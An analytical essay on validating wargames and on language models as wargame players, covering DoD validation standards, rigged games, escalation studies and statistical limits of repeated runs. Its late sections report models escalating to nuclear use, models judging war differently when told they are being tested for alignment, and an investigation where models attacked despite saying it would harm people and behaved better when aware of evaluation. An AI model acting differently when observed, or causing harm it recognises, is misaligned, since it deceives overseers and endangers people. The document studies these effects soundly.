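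*Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (Davis, 2017) reports a study that deliberately combined a model with a human game. Paul Davis, who had directed the work on Ivans and Sams, began with a theory-based model for crisis planning on the Korean peninsula. A human game in Seoul was then designed to explore which options people would consider, how they would judge them and what they were unsure about. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but also exposed shortcomings, so additional options and considerations were added to the model.

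As with the space model, the shortcomings are more informative than the agreement, because players may share the model builder's assumptions about how leaders in a Korean crisis think. The study didn't test forecasting, and it completed one round of the process, so it doesn't show whether a second game would have exposed as many gaps as the first.

*An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (2022) connects this approach with running a model under different assumptions about Red's thinking, much as RAND had done with its Ivans. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, suggest that artificial intelligence could help human and simulated players understand how an adversary with mistaken impressions might reason. Some researchers now have language models make the players' decisions, so they don't have to write every rule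 by hand.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious objection to exploratory modeling is that running a model under a million combinations of inputs can't reveal anything about a factor the model leaves out. Bankes himself raises much of this objection. Modelers tend to represent in detail what they know how to model and ignore the rest, which systematically biases the results. Nobody can search every plausible model either, so the analyst's picture of the range of outcomes is imperfect, though it improves gradually with more runs.

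RAND's programmed leaders had gaps of this kind. Davis and colleagues limited most of their early work to wars that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, and they left out the short-term, personal political pressures that they thought could dominate real leaders' decisions in more ordinary crises. Both choices were sensible, since they were studying extreme conflicts and had to start somewhere. But adding more Ivans within the same framework would not have produced one who invaded Iran to stay in power.

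Games only partly make up for this. Players can bring up things the modeller forgot, but they usually start from a scenario the modeller helped to write. Davis recommends other approaches when there is no good model to start from, or when the main aim is to find ideas that go beyond existing boundaries.

The warning model assumes that each day gives the service a new, independent chance to notice the tanks. Trying more values of *d* would never show that this assumption could be wrong. If the neighbour has good camouflage, it may hide the tanks on all four days. In the extreme case, the service's chance of noticing over four days is the same as its chance on one day, and *d* has to be 0.9 instead of 0.44. An analyst would find this problem by asking why the service misses things, perhaps by talking to someone with experience of hiding tanks.

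## Checking games against validation standards

An analyst who asks why the warning service misses things is already doing validation, which means checking how well a model represents reality. The US Department of Defense, or DoD, requires this check for models and simulations that support its decisions. In Instruction 5000.61, whose current version took effect in September 2024, DoD (2024) defines three steps, which the warning model can illustrate:

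- Verification establishes that a model matches its developer's description and specifications. A programmer checks that the code really computes 1 − (1 − *d*)⁴.
- Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world, for a specific intended use. Somebody finds out whether each day really gives the service a new, independent chance of noticing the tanks.
- Accreditation is the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. A named official approves it for, say, deciding where to put sensors.

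A model can pass verification and fail validation, as the warning model would if its code were flawless but the days weren't independent.

The DoD standard MIL-STD-3022, *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Models and Simulations* (2008), provides templates for four documents. An accreditation plan sets the criteria the model must meet, and a second plan lists the tests. Two reports then record the test results, the model's limitations, and the official's accreditation decision.

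The program or dice table that an umpire uses in a DoD game easily fits these definitions, but the players do not. The instruction mentions "human in the loop events" as one way to use a model. It never refers to wargames or explains how to validate a person.

### Valid for what

Sargent (2012) argues in *Verification and validation of simulation models* that developers should judge a model's validity separately for each question it is meant to answer. They should also decide how accurate it has to be before, or very soon after, they start building it.

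In the strait game, the umpire gives each convoy a one-in-six chance of hitting a mine. If the real chance is one in three, the rule is still good enough for officers practising how to rescue a burning tanker. But it would mislead an analyst forecasting whether at least eight of ten convoys will get through, who would put the probability at 78 per cent instead of 30 per cent.

Designers don't always know a game's intended use. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) describes a sponsor's staff who explained what their boss most wanted from a game. Downes-Martin insisted on meeting the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them. Even an excellent game built to the staff's description could have been invalid for the sponsor's purpose.

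### Four kinds of validity

A game can resemble reality in some ways and not in others, so researchers distinguish several kinds of validity. The table gives a possible test of each for a game about an amphibious invasion.

| Validity | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | People who know the subject find the game reasonable | Officers who have run landings review the rules without knowing which side they favour |
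| Structural | The game has the same parts and connections as the real system | Reviewers list everything a landing needs, such as fuel, and look for it in the game |
| Process | The parts work on each other as they do in reality | Observers time how long troops take to unload in an exercise and compare the game |
| Predictive | The game's results match real outcomes | Analysts write down a probability before an event and score it afterwards |

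The last three come from a scheme John Raser proposed for games in 1971. His fourth type, psychological reality, is close to face validity but concerns how real the game feels to its players.

van Lankveld, Sehic and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Gaming Simulation Validity for Training Traffic Controllers*, applied Raser's scheme to a railway game. The Dutch rail company ProRail was about to remove 66 of the 250 track switches around Utrecht's main station. In the game, 22 traffic controllers spent an hour routing trains through the future layout, then rated statements about it from 1 to 5. On statements about the task, psychological reality averaged 3.7, process validity 3.6 and structural validity 3.3. When the statements compared the game with the normal workplace, process validity fell to 2.8.

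The researchers, who had also designed the game, concluded that its validity was medium to good. But a questionnaire records what people think of a game's structure and processes, so it tests face validity. Comparing the timing of simulated and real trains would have tested the process more directly. The researchers didn't test predictive validity because they consider it unnecessary for training games. That is sensible, but the scores are therefore no reason to trust the game to forecast delays at the rebuilt station.

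### Players, umpires and events without precedent

DoD requires validation documents to identify which version of a model was checked. That is hard to do for a wargame, because almost every session has new players, and returning players have learned from the last one. Reviewers could instead specify the kind of player, such as officers who have commanded amphibious ships, and run several teams to see how much the results vary.

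Variation between runs is hard to interpret. Sargent treats large differences between runs of a model as a possible reason to doubt it, but real commanders differ too. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) collects papers by practitioners who had met under the Military Operations Research Society, an American association of defence analysts. In his paper, Perla writes that a game is an unreliable predictor of how a real event would unfold if it plays out very differently each time. That is true for anyone who wants to predict a single course of events. But if China would have an even chance of winning a real invasion, a game that it wins in half the runs gives the right probability.

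Free adjudication is also hard to validate, because it has no written rules to check and an umpire who remembers a ruling can't make it again independently. John Hanley, in the same collection, replies that a repeatable result isn't necessarily valid. No war has repeated itself, so giving the same result every time doesn't make a simulation more realistic. This is a fair point, but reviewers still need a way to check the umpire. They could give the record of the moves to ten other umpires and compare their rulings. Agreement would show that the result didn't depend on one umpire's judgment, although all ten might share the same mistaken belief.

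People can also change a game while it is running. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer, who was leading a team of players, redesign one this way and seriously damage the results. Any earlier verification of the design would no longer have applied.

The worst problem for a forecaster is having no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. Suppose games give a 70 per cent chance to each of 20 independent events, and reviewers accept the games as accurate if at least 14 of the events happen. If the true chance is only 50 per cent, reviewers will wrongly accept the games about 6 per cent of the time. If it is 70 per cent, they will wrongly reject them 39 per cent of the time. Even 20 outcomes therefore make a rough test, and there are none for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan because it hasn't happened. When nobody can observe the real system, Sargent recommends exploring the model's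 behaviour thoroughly and comparing it with other models, but warns that this usually can't produce very high confidence.

### An invasion game in parts

Reviewers can still check some parts of an invasion game. Gary Schnurrpusch, another contributor to the 2017 collection, separates facts about weapons, such as range and the chance of a hit, from choices left to the players, such as how many missiles to fire. In a game set in the near future, the facts should match current test data and experience.

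| Part of the game | What reviewers can compare it with | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many missiles hit | Test firings and past attacks on ships | Performance in a large war |
| How fast troops land | Past landings and exercises | Landing under heavy missile attack |
| What commanders do | Doctrine, exercises and other players | Behaviour in real danger |
| Whether leaders go to war | Loosely similar crises | Nearly everything |

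For landings, reviewers could use what Sargent calls historical data validation, building a model from some of the data and testing it on the rest. CSIS, for instance, could fit its landing rule to Normandy and Okinawa and see whether it gives the right rate for the Falklands. A match would be encouraging, but it would be only one case. Exercise data also need caution, since Hanley cites comparisons in which they differed from combat data by factors of three, five, seven or more.

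No comparable check exists for the decision to go to war. In a game that opens with the invasion, the designers have already made that decision. They could leave it to the players, but nobody could show that the players decide as China's leaders would.

How much validating a game improves a forecast depends on what is being forecast. The chance that China conquers Taiwan is the chance that it invades multiplied by the chance that an invasion succeeds. Suppose careful checks show that the chance of success is between 30 and 40 per cent, while the chance of an invasion could be anything from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The chance of conquest is then between 0.15 and 2 per cent. Learning that the chance of success is exactly 35 per cent would narrow this range only to between 0.18 and 1.75 per cent.

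The general rule follows from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. If the errors in *a* and *b* are independent, their variances add:

Var(log *ab*) = Var(log *a*) + Var(log *b*).

The total can't be smaller than either term, so the forecast is no more reliable than its weakest necessary part. (Errors that happened to offset each other would break the rule, but a reviewer has no right to assume that they do.)

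The word "necessary" leaves room for conditional forecasts. A forecast of whether a landing would succeed if China invaded and the United States fought doesn't need the probability of either decision. Its weakest part might be the missile table or the players, and reviewers can address both.

### Errors in old professional games

John Curry collects and republishes professional wargames, many of them once secret. In *Professional Wargaming*, Curry (2020) compared how several armies' rules from the late Cold War treated the same events. In one, a Soviet T-62 tank fires at a stationary British Chieftain tank 750 metres away. A British set of rules gave the T-62 a 96 per cent chance of hitting and destroying the Chieftain with a single shot. An American set, *Dunn Kempf*, gave it 6 per cent over a 30-second turn. Two other sets gave 50 and 69 per cent. For an American anti-tank missile fired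 at a T-62, the estimates ran from 26 to 83 per cent.

These figures can't all be right, but Curry didn't compare them with combat, so we can't tell which was closest. They may all have been too high. Curry cites historical research that found soldiers shoot about ten times worse in battle than in realistic exercises, and the gap between battle and the firing range is even larger.

Even the US Naval War College's games between the world wars had large errors. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that nothing in the war with Japan had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Yet the college's 1936 rules and scenarios were based on the expectation of a decisive battle between big-gun fleets, fought mostly by day, with aircraft in a minor role and no convoys. In the war, air power dominated and most gun battles took place at night. The rules also didn't account for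 the long range of Japan's best torpedo, because American intelligence didn't know about it. Curry accepts that we can't tell from the rules alone what officers learned from playing.

Some games left out a necessary part. While playing a hobby game with detailed supply rules, Curry noticed that Soviet divisions had far too few trucks before the mid-1970s. If NATO had stood and fought, an invasion of Western Europe might have run out of supplies in three days. Curry found no sign of this weakness in the available professional games, although most such games are still classified or lost.

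The review's discussion of Ukraine shows how much a verdict on a game can depend on when it is made. A commercial board game from 2003 assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would commit as many. Curry compared it with the smaller war that began in 2014 and called the game's assumptions about scale completely wrong. Two years after the review appeared, Russia invaded with more than 150,000 troops, though NATO sent none to fight. The game gave no probability or date, so a reader could take either war as the test of whether it was right.

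Curry nevertheless considers professional games invaluable because leaders practise making decisions under pressure, find out what information they need and see the conflict from the other side. None of this requires an exact hit probability. However, Curry's sources for this are mostly handbooks and books by wargamers, and players can also learn bad habits from wrong rules. In one computer training simulation, soldiers regrouped too quickly after storming a building because the players were sitting together in a classroom and were not dazed or surrounded by dust.

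Curry also chose which games to examine, so the review can't show what share of wargames contain serious errors. He proposes comparing large samples of old games with what later happened, to find biases that designers could correct.

### Benign and malign games

Designers make honest mistakes, but people can also manipulate a game on purpose. The 2017 working group used two teams to study both problems. One team listed what makes well-intentioned, or benign, games useful to decision-makers and what gets in the way. The other worked out how to build a malign game, which Downes-Martin and colleagues define as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker into making poor decisions".

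A wargame's results are easy to skew. A designer can leave electronic warfare out of a game about missile targeting, let the sponsor lead Blue, or make the advocates of a new weapon its umpires. Afterwards, an editor can cut awkward events from the report. Some people do this because they sincerely believe they are right and want to keep out anything that might contradict them, not because they are corrupt.

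The group borrowed three warning signs from research on scientific fraud. People who committed fraud nearly always thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected exact replication. Wargamers often meet all three conditions. The group rightly adds that this doesn't prove deceit, because honest wargamers meet them too.

Its remedies include an independent review board with real authority, outside monitors during play, and sponsors who play Red instead of Blue. Blue must also be able to lose. One member guessed that the extra checking would add about 20 per cent to the time and cost of a game.

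The group's working definition of validity is less convincing. A valid game has objectives suited to gaming, follows its design, produces an honest and complete report, and wins the sponsor's acceptance. The group calls these conditions necessary but insufficient, and none of them requires comparing the game directly with the real world. Acceptance is an especially poor test because a malign game also needs it to succeed. The group recommends keeping play as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, provided these don't drive the design or the results. That may make a sponsor more willing to listen, but a forecaster should want to know how the game came out before anyone adjusted it to suit the sponsor.

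### Which standards games should meet

Some quantitative analysts want games to meet the same standards of rigour as models. Their case is strong for missile tables and landing rates, since Curry's tanks show what happens when nobody compares the numbers. The standards help much less with human behaviour, even when it is simulated. Campbell and Bolton report wide agreement that developers must validate models of human behaviour before putting them into military simulations, but much less agreement on what evidence is enough. Accreditation for another purpose doesn't help a forecaster either. An official might properly approve an invasion game for training staff, but that wouldn't show that the game is useful for estimating China's chances.

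Frederick Hartman, a member of the working group, thinks games differ too much from models to be validated in the usual way. Users can validate a model before relying on it, but he thinks nobody can determine whether a game is valid until play is over. Standards designed for games, such as the group's review boards and honest reports, are a better fit and would prevent some bad forecasts by exposing rigged games. But a game could meet all these standards and still be wrong about the world, so a forecaster would also need a record of past games and outcomes.

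Others think that games, as tools of discovery, should not have to be validated. Hanley warns that centralised standards would greatly reduce the benefits of gaming. Perla argues that if only strict logic counted, no creative leap would be valid, and that an insight should be judged by whether it leads to predictions or actions that turn out to be right. "Games do not predict—people do," Perla writes. This defence works well for ideas that somebody will test later, but it does not justify taking a probability straight from the game. It does suggest scoring the forecasts that players make before and after a game.

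## Language models as wargame players

A researcher can have a language model play the same wargame several hundred times in an afternoon and write down a forecast before every move. No one has managed to do either with admirals. Since 2024, games played by language models have revived the hope of estimating the probability of war by playing out a crisis many times.

### How a model-played game works

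A language model takes in text and produces text, so everything that happens in the game has to reach it in writing. In a model-played version of the strait game, a program would send the model playing Red a message each turn with four parts:

- The role prompt says which country the model leads, what its leader is like and perhaps what the country wants.
- The state of the world covers such things as where Blue's frigates are and how many mines Red has left.
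- The memory is a written record of earlier turns. The model keeps nothing between messages, so it knows only as much of the past as the program includes.
- The request asks for a move, either from a fixed menu or in the model's own words.

Blue's model gets its own version of the message. An adjudicator decides the results of both moves, the program updates the state of the world, and the next turn begins. If the models choose moves from a menu, the adjudicator can be a table of rules and a random number generator. For moves written in free text, designers use a person or another language model, because the adjudicator has to understand the text.

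Each of these parts can change the result. For instance, Red can't surprise Blue by charging tankers a toll if the menu lists only mines, missiles and small boats.

RAND's programmed leaders of the 1980s needed hand-written rules, but a language model can play from a one-paragraph description. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expect language models to make hundreds of runs possible in hours, compared with dozens over months with human players. With 400 runs, an analyst can estimate how often a game ends in war to within about 5 percentage points. Five free runs of CSIS's blockade game could narrow that frequency only to between about 5 and 85 per cent.

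### Early results

Two studies from 2024, both summarised in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), set expectations for later work. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, placed models in simplified conflicts, and several of them tended to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents.

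Those models are now several generations old, so their escalation rates are mostly of historical interest. The comparison with experts remains more useful, because many later studies have no human players.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

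In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numerical values that the program used for scoring. Their memory covered the last five turns, plus a longer record of the opponent's worst deceptions. Moves at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible learned that this was an accident.

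Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and 76 per cent of the games escalated to threats to destroy cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

If the games were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for tactical nuclear use would run from about 76 to almost 100 per cent, so luck can't explain the result, but the rules might. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Threats against cities had limited effect on territory until somebody had used a tactical weapon. The scenarios also favoured nuclear use. In one, both leaders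 were told that the side striking first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that then used a nuclear weapon was following its briefing.

Accidents also inflate some of the figures. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. An accident can also turn a nuclear threat into tactical nuclear use, which is the next option up.

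In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. For example, one of the scenarios with a deadline was about an imminent nuclear attack. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

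The models' predictions are closer to real forecasts than most of what wargames produce, because each was made before the move it predicted and Payne scored it afterwards. On a scale from −95 to 1,000, Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. GPT-5.2 usually predicted more restraint than its opponents showed. These scores measure how well the models predicted other language models in this game, and provide no evidence about how well they would predict governments.

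### Where the escalation comes from

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their own AI players to escalate but found that they didn't. In the scenario, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute faced a military crisis. The models wrote their moves freely and set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

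League and Dawson suggest that escalation may depend more on a game's objectives than on the models. They admit that they ran each version too few times to settle the matter. Their setup also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the goals and the free text, so they don't know which difference mattered.

Payne's models had no explicit overall goal either, but some of the scenarios came close to giving them one. In a dispute over minerals, for example, whoever held more territory after 15 turns won everything.

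A test at George Mason University's National Security Institute fits the idea that the instructions matter a great deal. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Over five turns, the model invented a legal justification, cut energy exports, staged media footage and sent armed coast guard ships to block an inspection. The attachés recognised much of this as Russian practice, and they disagreed over how to respond to some of its moves.

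The model never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it too logical and measured, without the volatility and personal brinkmanship they associate with Putin. Wolfe gives as a likely reason that the prompt made the model score its options with a penalty for escalation, which rewarded caution. The prompt also described institutions in some detail but said little about Putin's personality. Payne's rules instead rewarded the more severe move, and nearly every game went nuclear, whereas this game stayed below open conflict. The models and scenarios also differed, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence that the scoring affected escalation.

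Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie (one of the researchers behind SIGNAL) blame the training text. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They discuss their doubts in private, so a model trained on public text would learn the exaggeration.

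This is plausible but doesn't by itself explain why League and Dawson's models twice found peaceful ways out. Training text and objectives could also work together, if a model has learned to treat nuclear threats as a natural way to pursue a goal but doesn't make them without one.

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed model and one scenario that would vary whether players choose from a menu or write freely, and whether the game or the player sets the goal. With 100 runs of each of the four combinations, they could estimate each factor's overall effect by comparing 200 runs with the other 200, with a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points. The experiment would cost far less than a game with human players.

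Panda and Reddie have a more basic objection. They regard wargaming as a method for studying human judgement, so they consider it a category error to treat a contest between models as a wargame. Such a contest provides data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They would rather use models to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, suggest an adversary's replies and search hundreds of pages of debrief notes for patterns.

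League and Dawson agree that games played only by models provide much more information about models than about how people would fight, but they want to widen the definition of wargaming to cover any decision-maker. That part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology. The definition doesn't affect whether a model's choices track a government's, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

### Comparing versions of a game

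An experiment can measure an effect correctly even when it gets the overall level wrong, so comparisons between versions of a model-played game might be more trustworthy than a figure like 95 per cent. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 very simple games with four models. In each period, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended at the first attack or after ten periods. A player's best outcome was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, worst, being attacked while peaceful.

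| Version | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two players who don't know when the game will end | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

With 80 games in each version, the drop from 65 to 42.5 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 38 points, so messages probably reduce war between these models in this game.

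The rise in war with three players is harder to interpret, because adding a player also adds another chance for somebody to attack. If every player attacked independently and at the same rate, a 65 per cent chance of war between two would become 79 per cent among three, even if nobody became more fearful. The models differed a lot in how often they attacked, which makes this effect smaller. Chupilkin's better evidence for fear is the players' written reasoning, which shifted towards vulnerability and striking first.

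War broke out in every game with a known end, which matches a textbook argument called backward induction. In the last period neither player has any future peace to lose, so both attack. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth period, or in any earlier one. The models' output often included this argument explicitly, though they may have either derived it from the rules or repeated it from textbooks. Chupilkin recommends the method for probing theories and generating hypotheses, and doesn't claim that the results carry over to states.

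A larger study shows that inexpensive runs can create their own problems. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. The models chose from eight actions in each of five rounds. The share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. It was 10.9 per cent when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

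The archive holds 3,615 game files, but many don't come from games the models played. Programmers often test software with a mock, a stand-in that returns artificial answers without contacting the model. Adl and Williams sorted the files by signs such as response time, which was about 2 milliseconds for mock games and 24 seconds for real ones.

| Language of the game | Real | Mock | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
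| English | 2,185 | 317 | 70 |
| Danish | 0 | 428 | 98 |
| Chinese | 0 | 415 | 102 |

Adl and Williams report this and therefore treat comparisons between languages as exploratory, basing their main tests on the English games. But the English sample seems to include the mock games. At 30 actions each, all 2,572 English games would give 77,160 actions. Subtracting the 23 actions that Adl and Williams excluded for technical reasons leaves 77,137, exactly the number recorded in the sample. About 15 per cent of the games behind the main results are therefore mock or uncertain.

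One headline finding depends much more heavily on the doubtful files. Adl and Williams report that the United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 58 games, or 1.9 per cent of those without technical errors, and they draw lessons for diplomacy from how it happened. Of those 58 games, 49 were in Danish or Chinese, and none of the games in those languages counts as real. The effect of the coercion prompt could well remain if the mock games were excluded. Every file has a label, so checking would take little more than rerunning the analysis without them.

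### Telling a model that it is being tested

The comparisons above assume that a model's bias is about the same in each version of the game. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that adding one sentence to the prompt can break this assumption. Twenty models rated, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. Each description of the war gave a high or low value for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the ratings with a sentence added at the start saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

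Willingness fell for all twenty models, from an average of 20.7 to 7.3. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because the chance of success and domestic support counted for less, as the weight of civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase. So even an analyst who only wanted to compare a war likely to succeed with one likely to fail would get a different answer with the sentence than without it.

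Neither set of answers is obviously the natural one, because a request to rate a war from a list of five "high" or "low" values looks much like a test even if nobody calls it one.

Wording also affects whether models take part at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. The game framing makes the experiment possible, but it may also be why the models escalate as far as they do.

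### Models as umpires

A study with free-text moves and hundreds of runs needs an umpire that doesn't tire, usually another language model. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested how consistent such umpires are on 378 moves from nine games with scripted players. An umpire set the difficulty of each move, and a twenty-sided die decided whether it succeeded. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the umpire's ruling changed.

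Running a model again changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when the model could adjust the rulebook's difficulty, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the difficulty freely. Human umpires use the same two methods, called semi-rigid and free. The method made more difference than swapping one company's model for another's, which added about 3 percentage points.

Small chances of a ruling changing add up over a game. If an ending depends on ten rulings, and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. If each ruling has a 5 per cent chance, the figure is about 40 per cent.

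Averages can hide differences between rulings. A panel of four AI judges disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. Even with a similar success rate, the different rulings might have changed the events that someone studying why a particular crisis escalated would need to explain. Epstein points out that the experiment measures how much rulings vary, not which of them are right.

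### Why more runs don't remove bias

The earlier formula for forecasts from repeated games applies to language models too. With *b* for the bias, σ² for the variance of a single run and *n* for the number of runs, the mean squared error is

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

If the real chance of war is 30 per cent and the chance in the game is 50 per cent, then *b* is 0.2. A yes-or-no outcome with a 50 per cent chance has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

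| Runs | Bias squared | Variance divided by runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 54 points |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 25 points |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 21 points |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.00025 | 20 points |

(The typical error is the square root of the two parts added together.)

By the seventh run, the bias is already larger than the random error. After 1,000 runs, the random error is under 2 points, but the bias is still 20. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The analyst would report a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 47 to 53 per cent, which is narrow but far from the true value of 30 per cent.

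Human games have biases too, but a thousand runs of one model are like a thousand games by one player who forgets each game, rather than games by a thousand different players. Adding other models helps only where their biases differ. Suppose all models share 0.02 of the 0.04, perhaps from training on the same books on nuclear strategy, and the other 0.02 varies independently between models. Averaging ten models cuts the second part to 0.002 and the total to 0.022, but even averaging a hundred would leave the total above 0.02.

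Statistical significance has the same limit. Adl and Williams report a *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the effect of the coercion prompt. The value is that small partly because they counted each action as a separate observation, although the 30 actions in a game influence one another. Even a correctly calculated *p*-value that small would only rule out chance as the reason for a difference inside the game.

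### What to calibrate against

An analyst who knew the bias could correct for it. Payne argues that AI simulation is a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning, and finds that some of the models' behaviour resembles that of human leaders. But no people played Payne's game, so the study has no direct measure of the bias.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) made a more direct comparison by giving people and models the same geopolitical scenarios. Both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but the size of the increase differed and was largest for Mistral's model and smallest for Qwen. In political decisions, most models closely matched people's preference for coordinating with others. According to Adl and Williams, models matched people less closely in the scenarios about Arctic sovereignty than in the others. A correction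 that works for one crisis may therefore fail in the next, and Adl and Williams had no human players to check their own correction against.

A language model that matched human players would also copy their faults. If people go to war 15 percentage points more often in a game than they would in a real crisis, because nobody will die in the game, a model that imitates them perfectly will too.

League and Dawson suggest comparing models with a different standard, the best strategy according to game theory, where researchers can calculate it. This would show how well a model plays, which is useful for finding an adversary's strongest reply, but the best strategy is a poor guide to what people do. In Green's studies of real conflicts, game theorists correctly predicted the decisions about half as often as students who acted out the roles.

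Historical games can at least be checked against real outcomes, but those outcomes may be in the model's training data. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A researcher who scored that as a forecast would have counted it as correct. League and Dawson propose changing historical scenarios step by step to find the point at which a model stops repeating the record. A cleaner test would use crises that began after the model's training ended, with forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known.

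Such crises are scarce, and running more games doesn't produce more of them. Even 20 would make only a rough test, as in the earlier example.

The AI researchers Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin have called for an auditable safety case for the use of language models in wargames, meaning a structured argument that outsiders can check. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which is about groups of AI agents in general, lists what such a case should contain. A navy that wants a model to play Red might build its case as follows.

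| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The navy underestimates how far Red will go and sends too few escorts |
| Claim | The model attacks convoys about as often as experienced human Red players do |
| Evidence | 40 games with human players and 400 with the model, from the same starting position |
| Defeaters (facts that would undermine the claim) | The model is more cautious when it recognises a test |
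| Monitoring | The navy repeats the comparison after any change to the model, prompt or rules |

*Institutional Red-Teaming* sensibly points out that only the procedure, not the numbers, carries over to a new setting. The claim in the example is also modest, though well supported. It compares the model with human players, so it could justify using the model to save their time. The navy would need evidence about governments to justify a forecast of what Red's government will do.

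### When the real decision-maker is an AI

Suppose Red's leaders ask a language model for advice in a real crisis. If Blue's analysts put the same model in a game, they are studying the actual adviser, not a stand-in for a person. Panda and Reddie's objection then doesn't apply to the advice, but it still applies to the leaders, who may ignore that advice. League and Dawson expect such teams of people and AI to become more common, and think knowing what an adversary's model tends to recommend could be an advantage.

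The game would have to use the same version of the model, with similar instructions and information, and Blue may not know any of these. Even a perfect copy might behave differently if it recognises that it is in a game.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, provides evidence of this. It reports that most of the models tested went ahead with an attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Blue's analysts therefore couldn't learn what the model would do just by asking it. Awareness of being evaluated generally led models not to attack, and the investigators thought this might partly explain why one newer model behaved better. They left GPT-6 Astra out of one comparison because it too often showed signs of thinking that the situation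 was simulated.

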